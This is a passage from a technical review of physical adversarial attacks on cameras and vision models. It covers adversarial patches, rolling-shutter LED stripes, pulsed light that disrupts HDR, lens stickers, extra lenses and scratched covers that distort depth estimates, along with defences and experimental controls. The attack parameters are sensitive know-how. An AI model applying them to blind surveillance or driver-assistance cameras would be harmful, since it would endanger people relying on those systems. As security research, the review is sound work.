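| Patch removal (SAC) | 70.0 | 68.3 | 95.8 |
| Retraining on the version without ISP | 0.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Retraining on the random version | 5.8 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Retraining on the full version | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

JPEG compression made two of the three attacks considerably stronger, although Wei and colleagues call it ineffective. It also cut the full method's advantage over the version without an ISP from 25.8 points to 2.5. Anyone who compared the versions only on compressed photos might conclude that the alternating rounds had hardly helped.

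The cause of this effect is unclear. In the digital test, compression changed average precision by less than one point, both with the patches and without an attack. Many people in the physical photos may have had scores just above 0.25, in which case a small drop would have been enough to hide them. The scores of the unpatched person after compression would help show whether JPEG strengthened the patch or made everyone harder to detect.

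SAC ("segment and complete") looks for a patch in the picture and removes it. It raised average precision against the full method from 37.7% to 46.0% in the digital test, but changed none of the three physical success rates. SAC may have failed to find the printed patches, which look different from pasted ones once a camera has captured them.

Retraining the detector on correctly labeled attacked images, called adversarial training, worked far better and cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 10.8%. It lowered average precision on images without an attack by at most one point. It also worked against versions of the attack that the detector had not trained on, but all three versions come from the same method and may look alike.

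The retrained detectors may have learned to treat the patch as a sign of a person. Their average precision was between 91.6% and 96.3% on attacked images, but only about 84% on images without an attack. If every patch in the training images is attached to a person, a detector can easily find people by recognising the patch. A detector that relies on this could still miss a person with a very different patch, or report a person where a patch hangs on a wall. Wei and colleagues don't report tests for either error, or a new attack computed against the retrained detectors.

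### Parts of the camera that CAP leaves out

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation does not include exposure time, aperture or ISO (the sensor's gain setting), but they still expect their conclusions to hold more generally. The omitted settings affect blur, noise and clipping before the ISP receives the image. The physical test offers some support for this expectation because the six devices used their own exposures and lenses, but it included only four sessions.

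Their conference slides propose, as future work, adding a lens to the simulator and testing on more cameras, including industrial sensors and a Hikvision model, and on detectors unknown to the attacker. The six devices in the test were consumer cameras and phones, although surveillance cameras are an obvious target for a patch that hides people. Cheng and colleagues had already simulated lens blur and the pixel grid for distant patches, but fitted their simulation to photographs from a phone. None of the attacks discussed here combines that kind of optical model with CAP's alternating rounds.

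### Later work

*Challenging AI+Camera Systems with Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a later preprint on CAP's approach, uses the same contest between an attack module and an adjustable proxy ISP. It also reports success on two cameras and four smartphones. Because the setup is so similar, the preprint appears to be an extension of CAP and does not count as an independent replication.

In *ProjAttacker*, the attacker projects a pattern onto a face to impersonate someone else. Liu and colleagues combine the six-parameter proxy ISP with a model of how skin reflects the projected light. The model starts with the spectra of the projector and sunlight, applies a reflectance curve for Asian skin, and converts the result to RGB through the XYZ colour matching functions. Those functions describe a standard human observer rather than a camera sensor, so the proxy can vary the colour processing but cannot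 restore differences caused by each sensor's filters. The reflectance curve may also suit other skin tones less well. *ProjAttacker* reports 50 physical tests of the projector's alignment with the face, but these do not show how success varies between cameras.

Other projector attacks address a change in the camera's position rather than a change of camera. *CAPAA* (2025), which is unrelated to CAP, trains one projection to fool several classifiers even when the camera moves. *VIPA* (2026) builds a 3D model of the scene and predicts what a camera would record from each viewpoint. The model includes a gamma value for the camera, but the attack is optimized over a set of viewpoints and classifiers, not a set of cameras.

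In 2026, Zhao and colleagues reviewed attacks that use ISPs and named CAP and *ProjAttacker* as the examples of physical attacks optimised through a simulated ISP. They claim that their own method, ISPCloak, works across sensors because the physics of sensor noise is universal. In one test, adding the simulated ISP raised its success rate from 62.73% to 81.54%. But ISPCloak alters image files, so its patterns don't have to remain effective after an unknown camera photographs them. None of these later studies independently repeats CAP's six-camera test.

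## Attacks that exploit shutters, exposure fusion and lenses

Some attacks rely on a particular way of recording an image, such as reading the sensor row by row or merging several exposures. Their results therefore depend on the hardware by design, unlike those of a camera-agnostic patch, which has to work however the camera records and processes it.

In their review of vehicle-camera security, Kühr and colleagues sort attacks by the layer of the pipeline they act on. Of the 42 security papers in the review, 14 fall under the physical world, 15 under the sensor layer (including the lens), five under the data preparation layer (including the ISP) and eight under the application layer, where the models run. Seven of the 15 sensor papers exploit the rolling shutter. None of the 42 explicitly targets the processing on the sensor chip, where some cameras merge exposures.

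### Rolling shutter

A global-shutter camera exposes all its rows of pixels at once, while a rolling-shutter camera, the usual kind in phones, exposes each row slightly later than the row above. If a lamp flickers too fast for people to notice, successive rows in a rolling-shutter camera receive different amounts of its light, and horizontal stripes appear in the picture.

*Invisible Perturbations* describes an attack that uses coloured LEDs to produce stripes that mislead an image classifier. The lamp's effect on row *y* is

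$$\bar{L}_y=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T L(s_y+u)\,du$$

where *L* is the lamp's brightness over time, *s_y* is the moment when row *y* starts its exposure, *T* is the exposure time, and *u* is the time since the row's exposure began. Each row therefore records an average, and a longer exposure blurs the stripes.

The researchers used a Samsung Galaxy S7, which takes about 10 microseconds to read a row and about 30 milliseconds to read all 3,024. An exposure of 1/2000 of a second averages the light over 50 rows, and one of 1/250 averages it over 400. Smooth stripes that repeat every 240 rows would keep 93% of their contrast at 1/2000, 56% at 1/750 and 17% at 1/250.

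In the main physical test, the LEDs lit a coffee mug to make the classifier label it "perfume". The success rates given earlier, 84% at 1/2000 of a second and 72% at 1/750, come from 167 and 194 photos of the mug taken from various viewpoints. The researchers computed a separate light signal for each exposure, so success was lower at the longer exposure even though the attack had been adapted to it. In a separate test of exposure times, success was about 94% at 1/750 and shorter, and the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. The two figures for 1/750 may differ because the viewpoint varied less in the second test.

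Without the attack signal, the classifier recognised the object in every photo. Stripes can only change a picture in limited ways, so the researchers first looked for wrong labels that were easy to reach, such as "perfume". Even among these, simulated success rates ranged from 99% for getting a mug classified as perfume to 35% for getting a rifle classified as binoculars.

The attack works best when the LEDs are brighter than the other light, and the researchers suggest using it in dim or controlled indoor settings. But in a dim room, a camera on automatic often chooses an exposure of 1/100 of a second or longer, unless the LEDs are bright enough to shorten it, and the attack did not work at such exposures. Someone who repeats the experiment with automatic exposure might therefore find no effect, even with the same phone and lamp.

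A different camera would also record the same signal at a different size. If it reads 1,080 rows at 15 microseconds each, it takes 16 milliseconds to record a picture and captures only about half of the signal, so each stripe covers nearly twice as much of the picture's height. The physical results in *Invisible Perturbations* come from one phone, so they do not show how well a signal transfers to other cameras. Later work suggests that attackers still have to measure the target camera. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of optical attack and lists rolling-shutter attacks among those that need such measurements.

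### Pulsed light and temporal HDR

Temporal HDR works only if the light stays the same while the camera takes its exposures. Domeke and colleagues violate this condition with FLASH, an attack that aims a pulsed lamp at the camera.

Suppose the scene adds 0.02 to a pixel's value every millisecond, and the pixel's maximum is 1. A 1-millisecond exposure records 0.02 and a 16-millisecond exposure records 0.32, and both give the same brightness after division by the exposure time. A pulse then adds 0.8 to one of them. If it falls in the long exposure, the pixel clips and only the noisier short exposure is usable. If it falls in the short exposure, that exposure makes the scene look 41 times as bright as it is, and the result depends on how the camera's software combines the two conflicting values. For example, tone mapping might treat the scene as very bright and darken the whole picture.

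Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras in a dark room, with the lamp 2 metres away pointing at the lens. They recorded with each camera under four conditions, which were no lamp, steady light of the same measured strength, random flashing and FLASH. One camera, a Raspberry Pi HQ, ran without HDR. The table compares FLASH with the two controls that used light. A frame is "extremely dark" if its brightness is at least 80% below that of the control.

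| Camera | Median change from steady light | Extremely dark frames | Median change from random flashing | Extremely dark frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | +213.9% | 50.0% | +10.4% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | −42.6% | 33.7% | −46.8% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | +317.6% | 0% | +162.3% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | +350.9% | 0% | +4.3% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | +159.1% | 0% | −6.8% | 0% |
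| onn Indoor Camera | −4.6% | 0% | −5.2% | 0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (no HDR) | −41.5% | 1.0% | +269.4% | 6.3% |

The same lamp made some cameras' pictures much darker and others' much brighter. The overall brightness of the onn camera's pictures hardly changed, but the contrast between the target and its background fell by 48.8% compared with steady light.

The Wyze camera provides the best evidence that pulse timing matters, because comparing FLASH with either control gave nearly the same result. FLASH also made the camera switch on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials, as it does when visibility is poor. Neither control did this in any of its ten trials.

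"Extremely dark" does not mean darker than the room without the lamp, though. In one comparison of the Wyze recordings, the median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 with steady light, 81.5 with random flashing and 9.0 with FLASH. A frame that looked exactly like the unlit room would be 84% below the steady-light level and would count as extremely dark. The attack made the picture slightly darker than it was with no lamp at all, which is still surprising for a camera with a bright light shining into it. (These medians imply a larger drop than the 42.6% in the table, so the two sets of figures probably do not summarise the same frames.)

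On the iPhone, the exact timing seems to matter less. If random flashing also darkened half of the frames, and the analysis pairs frames one by one, a quarter of the pairs would match a dark FLASH frame with a bright control frame, which is close to the 24.9% figure. The small median change from random flashing also fits this explanation. In a dark room, some exposures may fall between flashes whatever the rhythm.

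The results from the HQ camera, which has no HDR, are another reason for caution. At least 27% of its frames were at least 50% darker than either control, although few were at least 80% darker. Domeke and colleagues conclude that strong flashing can disturb cameras without HDR too, but that the most extreme darkening occurred on cameras with HDR or similar processing. However, the HQ camera also differs from the others in its lens, sensor and software, so HDR may not explain the difference. They also could not see the separate exposures in the commercial cameras, so they could not confirm that merging them caused the darkening.

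The effect also depends heavily on distance and ambient light. In a separate comparison with the unlit scene, FLASH raised the iPhone's median brightness by 60.6 units at 2 metres and 12.6 at 8 metres. The change was an increase of 60.4 units with the room light at 0 lux, but a decrease of 6.1 at 27 lux, which is still dim. In simulated daylight, the change stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings.

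The eighth platform was a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device, in a parked car with the lamp 3 metres ahead. Its OpenPilot software normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked it, but with FLASH it showed neither. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign only became brighter. The control was the same scene with the lamp off, so ordinary dazzle could explain some or all of the result. The pictures also contain a dark horizontal band, which a rolling shutter can produce from pulsed light without any HDR.

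### Rejecting an inconsistent exposure

Domeke and colleagues also propose a defence in which software checks the exposures before merging them. It compares the brightness of each one with a clean or recent reference, discards any that differ too much, and builds the picture from the rest.

The software was tested on 756 simulated night scenes, each with three exposures. The false light was added only to the longest exposure. The software identified the affected exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median brightness error in the final image fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

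This is an easy version of the problem because only one exposure is wrong, and it is always the same one. A real pulse could affect two of the three, and a harmless change, such as a lamp coming on, could look like an attack. The prototype also adds about 109 milliseconds per picture, while a camera at 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each picture. Domeke and colleagues did not test the defence inside a real camera because commercial cameras don't give access to the separate exposures.

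### Stickers on the lens

Phan and colleagues changed what a monitor displayed so that the error would occur with only one lens. An attacker with physical access to the camera can change its optics instead.

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, covered a lens with a mostly transparent sticker that carries six small coloured dots. A dot this close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in the picture as a large, faint spot. They model one spot as

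$$x'(p)=(1-\alpha(p))\,x(p)+\alpha(p)\,\gamma,\qquad \alpha(p)=\alpha_{\max}\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{|p-c|^2}{r^2}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where *x*(*p*) is the original value of pixel *p*, γ is the dot's colour, and *c* and *r* are the spot's centre and radius. The maximum opacity is α_max, and β sets how abruptly the edge fades.

Optimising all these values without constraints produces spots that no sticker can create. Li and colleagues therefore photographed 50 printed dots with their camera, fitted the radius, opacity and edge to the photos, and then optimised only the positions and colours. They also found that shrinking a printed dot below a certain size makes the spot fainter rather than smaller.

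The fitted values therefore apply to only one lens. A dot 1 mm wide directly in front of a 3.3 mm lens opening, like that of the phone in the earlier focus example, blocks about 9% of the light, but the same dot in front of a 2 mm opening blocks 25%. The same sticker would produce a much stronger spot on the camera with the smaller opening.

Li and colleagues filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug through their stickers, in five videos of 1,000 frames. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 43% to 61% of the frames (52.5% on average) and the correct label in 27%. Most of the wrong labels were the one the attacker chose, so the dot pattern had an effect beyond that of a dirty lens. Filming through randomly placed dots would have shown how many of the other errors came from simply obscuring the lens.

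The attack succeeded more often in the videos than in the digital test. The sticker meant to get a keyboard classified as a mouse worked in 55% of video frames but on only 36% of ImageNet keyboards. This difference does not show that a real lens strengthens the attack, because the video shows one keyboard from many angles, while the digital test covers many different keyboards.

### An extra lens in front of the camera

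A depth-estimation model infers distance from a single picture, partly from how large things look. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, put an extra lens in front of the camera to change that size. A concave lens makes a car look smaller and therefore farther away. For distant objects, their equations reduce to roughly

$$\frac{\text{estimated distance}}{\text{true distance}}\approx 1+\frac{b-f_c}{F}$$

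where *b* is the gap between the extra lens and the camera lens, *f_c* is the camera's focal length, and *F* is the focal length of the concave lens, taken as positive here.

They tested the attack on a FLIR camera mounted on a car and on an iPhone 12 Pro Max. The table gives the model's average estimates, in metres, over the nine concave-lens settings they used with both cameras.

| True distance | Predicted with lens | FLIR, no lens | FLIR, with lens | iPhone, no lens | iPhone, with lens |
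|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.10 | 6.50 | 6.03 | 6.89 | 7.08 |
| 9 | 10.66 | 8.60 | 9.44 | 9.94 | 11.40 |
| 12 | 14.22 | 11.67 | 11.96 | 12.67 | 14.08 |

On the iPhone, the lens raised the average estimate at every distance, by 3% to 15%. On the FLIR camera, it raised the estimate by 10% at 9 metres, hardly changed it at 12 metres, and lowered it at 6 metres, the opposite of the intended effect. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the error to blur from the extra lens.

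They report an average error of 11.48% for the concave lens and conclude that the attack works similarly on both cameras. However, this figure measures how far the estimates are from the predicted distance, so it does not show how much the lens changed them. Even with no extra lens, the estimates were off by 8% on average.

Zhou and colleagues' predictions use the wrong focal length for the camera. They use 26 mm, which for this iPhone is the 35 mm equivalent, a figure that describes the field of view. The real focal length is about 5 mm. As a result, with a gap of 2 cm, their formula predicts that a concave lens will make a car at 6 metres seem nearer, at 5.82 metres, although such a lens makes everything look smaller and therefore farther away. Using 5 mm would raise the predictions in the table by 4% to 11% of the true distance, depending on the lens.

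Convex lenses, which should make objects seem nearer, were less predictable. The average error was 29.84%, even after Zhou and colleagues excluded cases where blur stopped an object detector from finding the car. In one test with a car at 6 metres, the formula predicted 1.74 metres, but the model estimated 4.57 metres with the iPhone and 15.59 metres with the FLIR camera.

### Scratches that need a bright light

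A scratch on a lens or its cover has little effect on the image in even light, but it spreads a headlight or a bright reflection into a streak. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, searched for scratches whose streaks would fall near a vehicle and change its estimated distance.

The attacker can't place the streak freely. The scratch determines the streak's direction, the position of the light determines where along the scratch's line it appears, and the camera's defocus determines its length. With two scratches, the attacker can choose only four numbers: an angle and an offset for each scratch.

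In simulations on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings, optimised scratches made vehicles seem up to 32% nearer or 36% farther away at night. For the two depth models that gave these results, random scratches changed the distance estimates by −3% and +6%. When He and colleagues tested optimised scratches on new scenes and vehicles at similar distances and angles, between 24% and 92% of the effect remained, depending on the depth model, the time of day and whether the scratches were meant to make vehicles seem nearer or farther away.

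For the physical test, they mounted two cameras of the same model one above the other and scratched the cover of only one. As a car drove towards the cameras, the largest shift was close to 30%, at a distance of about 20 metres. The effect was strongest between 15 and 30 metres. It was similar with acrylic and glass covers.

Two controls support the result. With clean covers on both cameras, the estimates agreed to within about 1.5% by day, but differed by 3.3% and 5.7% at night for the two models tested. With the scratched cover on and the car's lights off, the average change at night was +0.1% and −1.6%. The scratch therefore had an effect only when the lights were on, but night-time shifts of a few percent could come from differences between the cameras. The comparison was with an unscratched cover, so it does not show how much an accidental scratch would change the estimates.

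Headlights can also blind a camera whose cover is not scratched. When the car's lights pointed straight at the cameras, the 3D detector missed the car in 100% of frames with the scratched cover and 6.1% with the clean one. With high beams, it missed the car every time with both covers. Without a clean cover for comparison, researchers could have attributed all the high-beam failures to the scratch.

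### What the attacker has to know about the camera

ISPCloak, a method by Zhao and colleagues, disguises AI-generated images by imitating the traces a camera leaves in a photo, because a detector may treat missing traces as a sign that an image is artificial. The imitated traces need to be believable but don't need to match a particular camera.

The table groups the attacks by the layers that Kühr and colleagues define. Their review covers rolling-shutter attacks as a class, and the other attacks are placed using the same definitions.

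| Attack | Layer | What the attacker must know about the camera | Cameras in physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling shutter | Sensor | Row readout time and exposure time | One phone |
| FLASH | Sensor or data preparation | That it merges successive exposures | Seven cameras and one driver-assistance device |
| Sticker | Sensor (lens) | How it blurs and colours a dot on the lens | One |
| Extra lens | Sensor (lens) | Focal length and distance to the extra lens | One vehicle camera and one phone |
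| Scratch | Sensor (lens) | Focal length, aperture, sensor size, focus and distance to the scratch | One model, and one stereo camera |
| ISPCloak | Data preparation | A realistic model of noise and processing | None |

Small errors in this knowledge can matter. He and colleagues calculate that moving the scratch from 13 to 20 mm in front of the lens shortens the streak by 35%, and that a 3% error in focal length changes it by 6%. They did not test cameras behind a windscreen, where the scratch would be farther from the lens and the glass is curved. Unlike FLASH and the extra lens, the sticker and scratch attacks also require the attacker to query a model during optimisation.

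Only FLASH and the extra lens have results from several clearly different cameras, and both sets of results varied by camera. The scratch test with the stereo camera supports the general principle, since a scratch on one of its two lenses made a surface 21 metres away appear to be about 2 metres away. But that test measured a different kind of failure, and repeating the main test with glass instead of acrylic changed only the cover.

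FLASH requires less knowledge than the other attacks that target a camera, and Domeke and colleagues count this as an advantage. An attacker who doesn't know the camera can still switch on the lamp, but can't predict whether the picture will go dark, become brighter or barely change.

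## Experiments that separate the attack's effect from the camera's

A detector may miss a person with a patch because of the pattern, because the patch covers part of the body, or because the camera took a poor picture. To separate these causes, an experimenter needs three sets of photographs from every camera: one with no patch, one with the adversarial patch, and one with a control patch of the same size and similar brightness but no adversarial pattern.

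### What the control patch changes

The table gives invented counts of the people detected in 100 images per condition. The ASR in the last column is calculated relative to the detections with the control patch instead of those with no patch.

| Camera | No patch | Control patch | Attack | ASR against no patch | ASR against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 95 | 40 | 59% | 58% |
| B | 80 | 62 | 35 | 56% | 44% |

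A harmless square removes 3 detections on camera A and 18 on camera B. The adversarial pattern removes another 55 on camera A but only another 27 on camera B. The attack seems to work almost equally well on both cameras when compared with the images with no patch, because that comparison includes the square's effect.

Even 100 images per condition are few for this comparison. If all the photographs are independent, a gap as large as the one between 58% and 44% would arise by chance about 14% of the time. With 200 images per condition and the same percentages, it would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

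The control patch should be as bright as the adversarial patch, because automatic exposure responds to brightness. One way to make such a control is to cut the adversarial patch into tiles and shuffle them, which keeps the average colour and brightness. The tiles should be large enough not to blur into a flat colour at the test distance.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, used a plain white square as a control. They tried to hide a green vase from the detector YOLOv2 with patches 2 inches (5 cm) wide, mounted on Plexiglas between the camera and the vase. They took 500 frames in each of 20 combinations of distance, position and lamp, and scored each patch *P* by

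$$S(P)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{f_{\varnothing,e}-f_{P,e}}{n}$$

where *E* is the set of combinations, *n* is the number of frames, and *f* counts the detections without a patch (∅) or with it. This is the attack gain averaged over all the combinations.

The three adversarial patches scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135. A blank square of white paper scored 0.241, which is higher than the weakest patch and 45% of the best patch's score. The white square and the two strongest patches each hid the vase in all 1,000 frames when it was in the centre, 15 or 20 inches behind the Plexiglas, under a halogen lamp. The patches probably covered most of the vase at those distances, so these frames don't show whether the pattern mattered.

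The baseline without a patch was just as important. When the vase was 1 inch behind the Plexiglas under an LED lamp, the detector never found it without a patch but found it in all 500 frames with the white square. The baseline should also match the other conditions in everything except the patch. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero always centred the vase for the baseline, so in half of their comparisons the vase's position changed too.

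Taking 500 frames of a still scene mostly repeats one test with new sensor noise. In about nine out of ten combinations with a patch, the count was below 50 or above 450. Removing the patch and vase and setting them up again several times would give more independent results.

### Photographing one scene with several cameras at once

When several cameras photograph a scene at the same moment, changes in pose and daylight affect all of them. But the cameras can't share one position, and if two are 20 cm apart, their viewing angles to a patch 3 m away differ by almost 4 degrees. The experimenter should therefore swap them halfway through. Biton and colleagues measured differences between consecutive pictures of a still scene, so each camera should also take several shots per condition.

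Simultaneous photographs form pairs, which makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose two cameras photograph a person with a patch 100 times. The detector misses the person on both cameras in 35 cases, only on camera A in 20 and only on camera B in 5, so camera A has 55 misses in total and camera B has 40. If the photographs were unrelated, totals this different would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The pairs give stronger evidence, because the 25 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 5 by chance 0.4% of the time.

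Like the six-camera test, this design can show that two cameras give different results, but not which part of the camera is responsible.

### Locking the automatic settings

Locking exposure, white balance and focus keeps the camera from using different settings for the attack and the control. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero locked all three. Schack and colleagues fixed the exposure time because automatic exposure would have traded image brightness against noise as they changed the room light.

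The experimenter can then do five runs: one with exposure, white balance and focus all locked, three with a single setting on automatic, and one with all three on automatic. Suppose the ASR is 70% with everything locked, 50% with automatic exposure, and still 70% with automatic white balance or automatic focus. Automatic exposure then accounts for the drop on that camera in that scene. The fully automatic run checks for combined effects, such as a darker picture making it harder for the autofocus to find contrast. Each run includes three kinds of photograph, so the design takes 15 sets per camera. None of the studies discussed here has used this design.

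The experimenter should choose the locked values with the control patch in view, because the attack patch could influence them. Some phones may keep adjusting local tone mapping or merging exposures after the user locks the exposure.

### Replaying one RAW capture through several ISPs

RAW replay separates the ISP's effect from that of the lens and sensor. The experimenter photographs the scene with no patch, with the control and with the attack, saves the RAW files, runs the same files through several ISPs, and gives all the resulting images to one model. The lens blur, photon noise, exposure and patch position are the same in every version of a photograph, so any difference in the results between versions must come from the ISP or a later step such as compression.

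Two earlier experiments each cover part of this design. Cidon and colleagues replayed phone RAW files through two photo programs, but without an attack. Phan and colleagues sent RAW data with a computed perturbation through four ISPs. They included a baseline by counting an attack as camera-specific only if the classifier recognised the clean image with every ISP. None of the studies discussed here has replayed RAW photographs of a printed patch.

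Each ISP needs its own baseline because processing changes a model's accuracy even without an attack. *ISP4ML* (2019) assessed a software ISP component by component. Processing raised the accuracy of a range of MobileNet classifiers by an average of 7.0% compared with RAW images, and tone mapping alone raised it by 5.8%. Every component helped except denoising, whose benefit was doubtful. Switching components on and off in the same way could show which ones weaken or strengthen a patch.

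If each camera's ISP can process the other camera's raw files, the experimenter can also separate the effect of the ISP from the effect of the lens and sensor. The ASRs in this table are invented.

| | Camera A's ISP | Camera B's ISP |
|---|---|---|
| Camera A's RAW files | 60% | 45% |
| Camera B's RAW files | 55% | 40% |

Here, changing the ISP costs 15 points with either camera's files, while changing the lens and sensor costs 5.

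RAW replay can't show how automatic exposure would have reacted to a different ISP's output, and a single file can't reproduce temporal HDR or denoising across several frames. Phones may process their "RAW" files before saving them. Each ISP also needs the right black level and colour settings for the sensor, or a poor conversion may look like a property of the ISP.

### Keeping some cameras out of the attack's training

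To show that a patch works on unknown cameras, researchers have to test it on cameras that played no part in making it. This excludes any camera whose photographs they used to optimise the patch, to fit a simulation or colour mapping, or to choose the best of several printed versions.

The number of cameras limits how far such a result generalises. If a patch works on six out of six randomly chosen cameras, the 95% interval for the share of all cameras on which it works runs from 54% to 100%. Taking more photographs with the same six cameras does not narrow that interval. The six cameras in the CAP test were all consumer devices, so they were not a random sample of all cameras.

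### A monitor in place of a print

With printed patches, the experimenter has to change sheets or shirts between conditions, and a person never stands exactly the same way twice. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* replaces the prints with a digital screen and the people with life-sized cardboard cut-outs. The screen can show every patch at the same position, size and angle. The controls are a black screen and random noise. The paper also reports tests on real people, but advises against directly comparing the scores of matching frames because the poses only roughly agree.

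A screen can also alternate between the attack and the control every few seconds, so that slow changes in the light affect both. Simulated scenes are even more repeatable. Yuan and Zhang keep one patch fixed and vary the view of it in a reconstruction of a real scene, but the software then has to simulate the camera as well.

The drawback of a screen is that it emits light. White paper that reflects 80% of the light in a room lit at 500 lux has a luminance of about 127 candelas per square metre. A screen set to 300 candelas per square metre is 2.4 times as bright as that paper, or 24 times as bright if the room is lit at 50 lux. A black screen emits almost no light, so it is a poor match for a colourful patch if the camera sets its exposure automatically.

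A screen also mixes its colours from red, green and blue light, which a sensor may record differently from ink. Its pixel grid can cause moiré. Its refresh can leave bands or uneven brightness in short exposures, as can the rapid flicker that many screens use to control their brightness.

The experimenter can reduce these effects by matching the screen's white to a sheet of paper beside it and choosing a shutter time that covers whole cycles. Repeating a few conditions with printed patches would show whether the results carry over. The lens test by Phan and colleagues does not settle this question either, because it showed the whole scene on a monitor.

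### What a paper has to report

Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, tried to replicate three published attacks printed on clothing. Niederhut copied the patterns from the papers' figures, had them printed on shirts, and filmed a wearer from 2 m away. All three had an ASR of 0% on three detectors, the same as a control shirt with a black-and-white checkerboard. The original papers had reported physical success rates of about 63% and 50% for two of the attacks.

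A pattern of Niederhut's own reached 89% on one of the detectors in the same kind of test, so the phone was able to record a successful attack. Niederhut acknowledges that the copying, printing, distance or camera resolution may have caused the failures, and the experiment can't separate these causes. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey by Wei and colleagues, also names clothing material and print quality as obstacles to reproducing physical attacks, and calls for agreed criteria.

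A paper should report at least the ten camera details in this table. The other columns show what three physical attack papers report.

| Detail | Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero | Niederhut | *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | e-CAM130_CUXVR | Google Pixel 7 | Not given |
| Lens module | 2.8 mm, f/2.8 | Not given | Not given |
| Camera software version | Not given | Not given | Not given |
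| Resolution | Not given | 1920 × 1080 | Not given |
| Shutter time | Fixed, no value | Not given | Not given |
| Gain | Constant, no value | Not given | Not given |
| Focus | Fixed, with patch and vase sharp | Not given | Not given |
| HDR state | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| File format | Not given | Video, format not given | Video, format not given |
| Resizing | Not given | Only for a separate resizing test | Not given |

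None of the three gives a shutter time, a gain value or the HDR state. The paper on dynamically optimised clusters notes that the choice of camera can significantly affect an attack, but does not name its own camera.

Resizing the test images can determine whether an attack succeeds. When Niederhut shrank them from 1920 × 1080 to 960 × 540 pixels, the attack success rate fell from 89% to 79%. At 480 × 270, it was 7%.

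A device's name may not be enough to identify its processing. Cidon and colleagues cite reports that phones of the same model can contain different ISPs, and a software update can change the processing too. It can also be hard to find out whether HDR was on, because some consumer cameras have no setting for it, as Domeke and colleagues point out. In that case, a paper can report the HDR state as unknown.

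Publishing the original files, including those with no patch and those with the control, would supply many of these details. Phone photographs usually store the shutter time, gain and lens data. Videos often lack these values for individual frames, so it is safer to lock the settings and write them down.

### When one camera is enough

Testing one camera is enough for a claim about that camera alone. An attacker who wants to get past a particular camera may not care how the patch works on others, and a security team might test the one at a building's entrance. One camera is also enough for a paper that shows only that an attack is possible.

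The test still has to cover the conditions in which the camera is used, including any night mode with a longer exposure or no infrared filter. It also needs the control patch, because if plain cardboard hides people as often as the adversarial patch does, the attacker doesn't need an adversarial pattern, and retraining the detector on such patterns would not solve the problem.

Testing on one camera is not enough to establish which patches work best in general, whether a defence protects other systems, or whether a model that withstood an attack is robust. A test on the wrong camera would miss a camera-specific attack like those by Phan and colleagues. The attacker may not have access to the deployed camera before printing the patch, or the operator may later replace the camera or update its software. The attacker then needs a patch that works on cameras that weren't used to train it.
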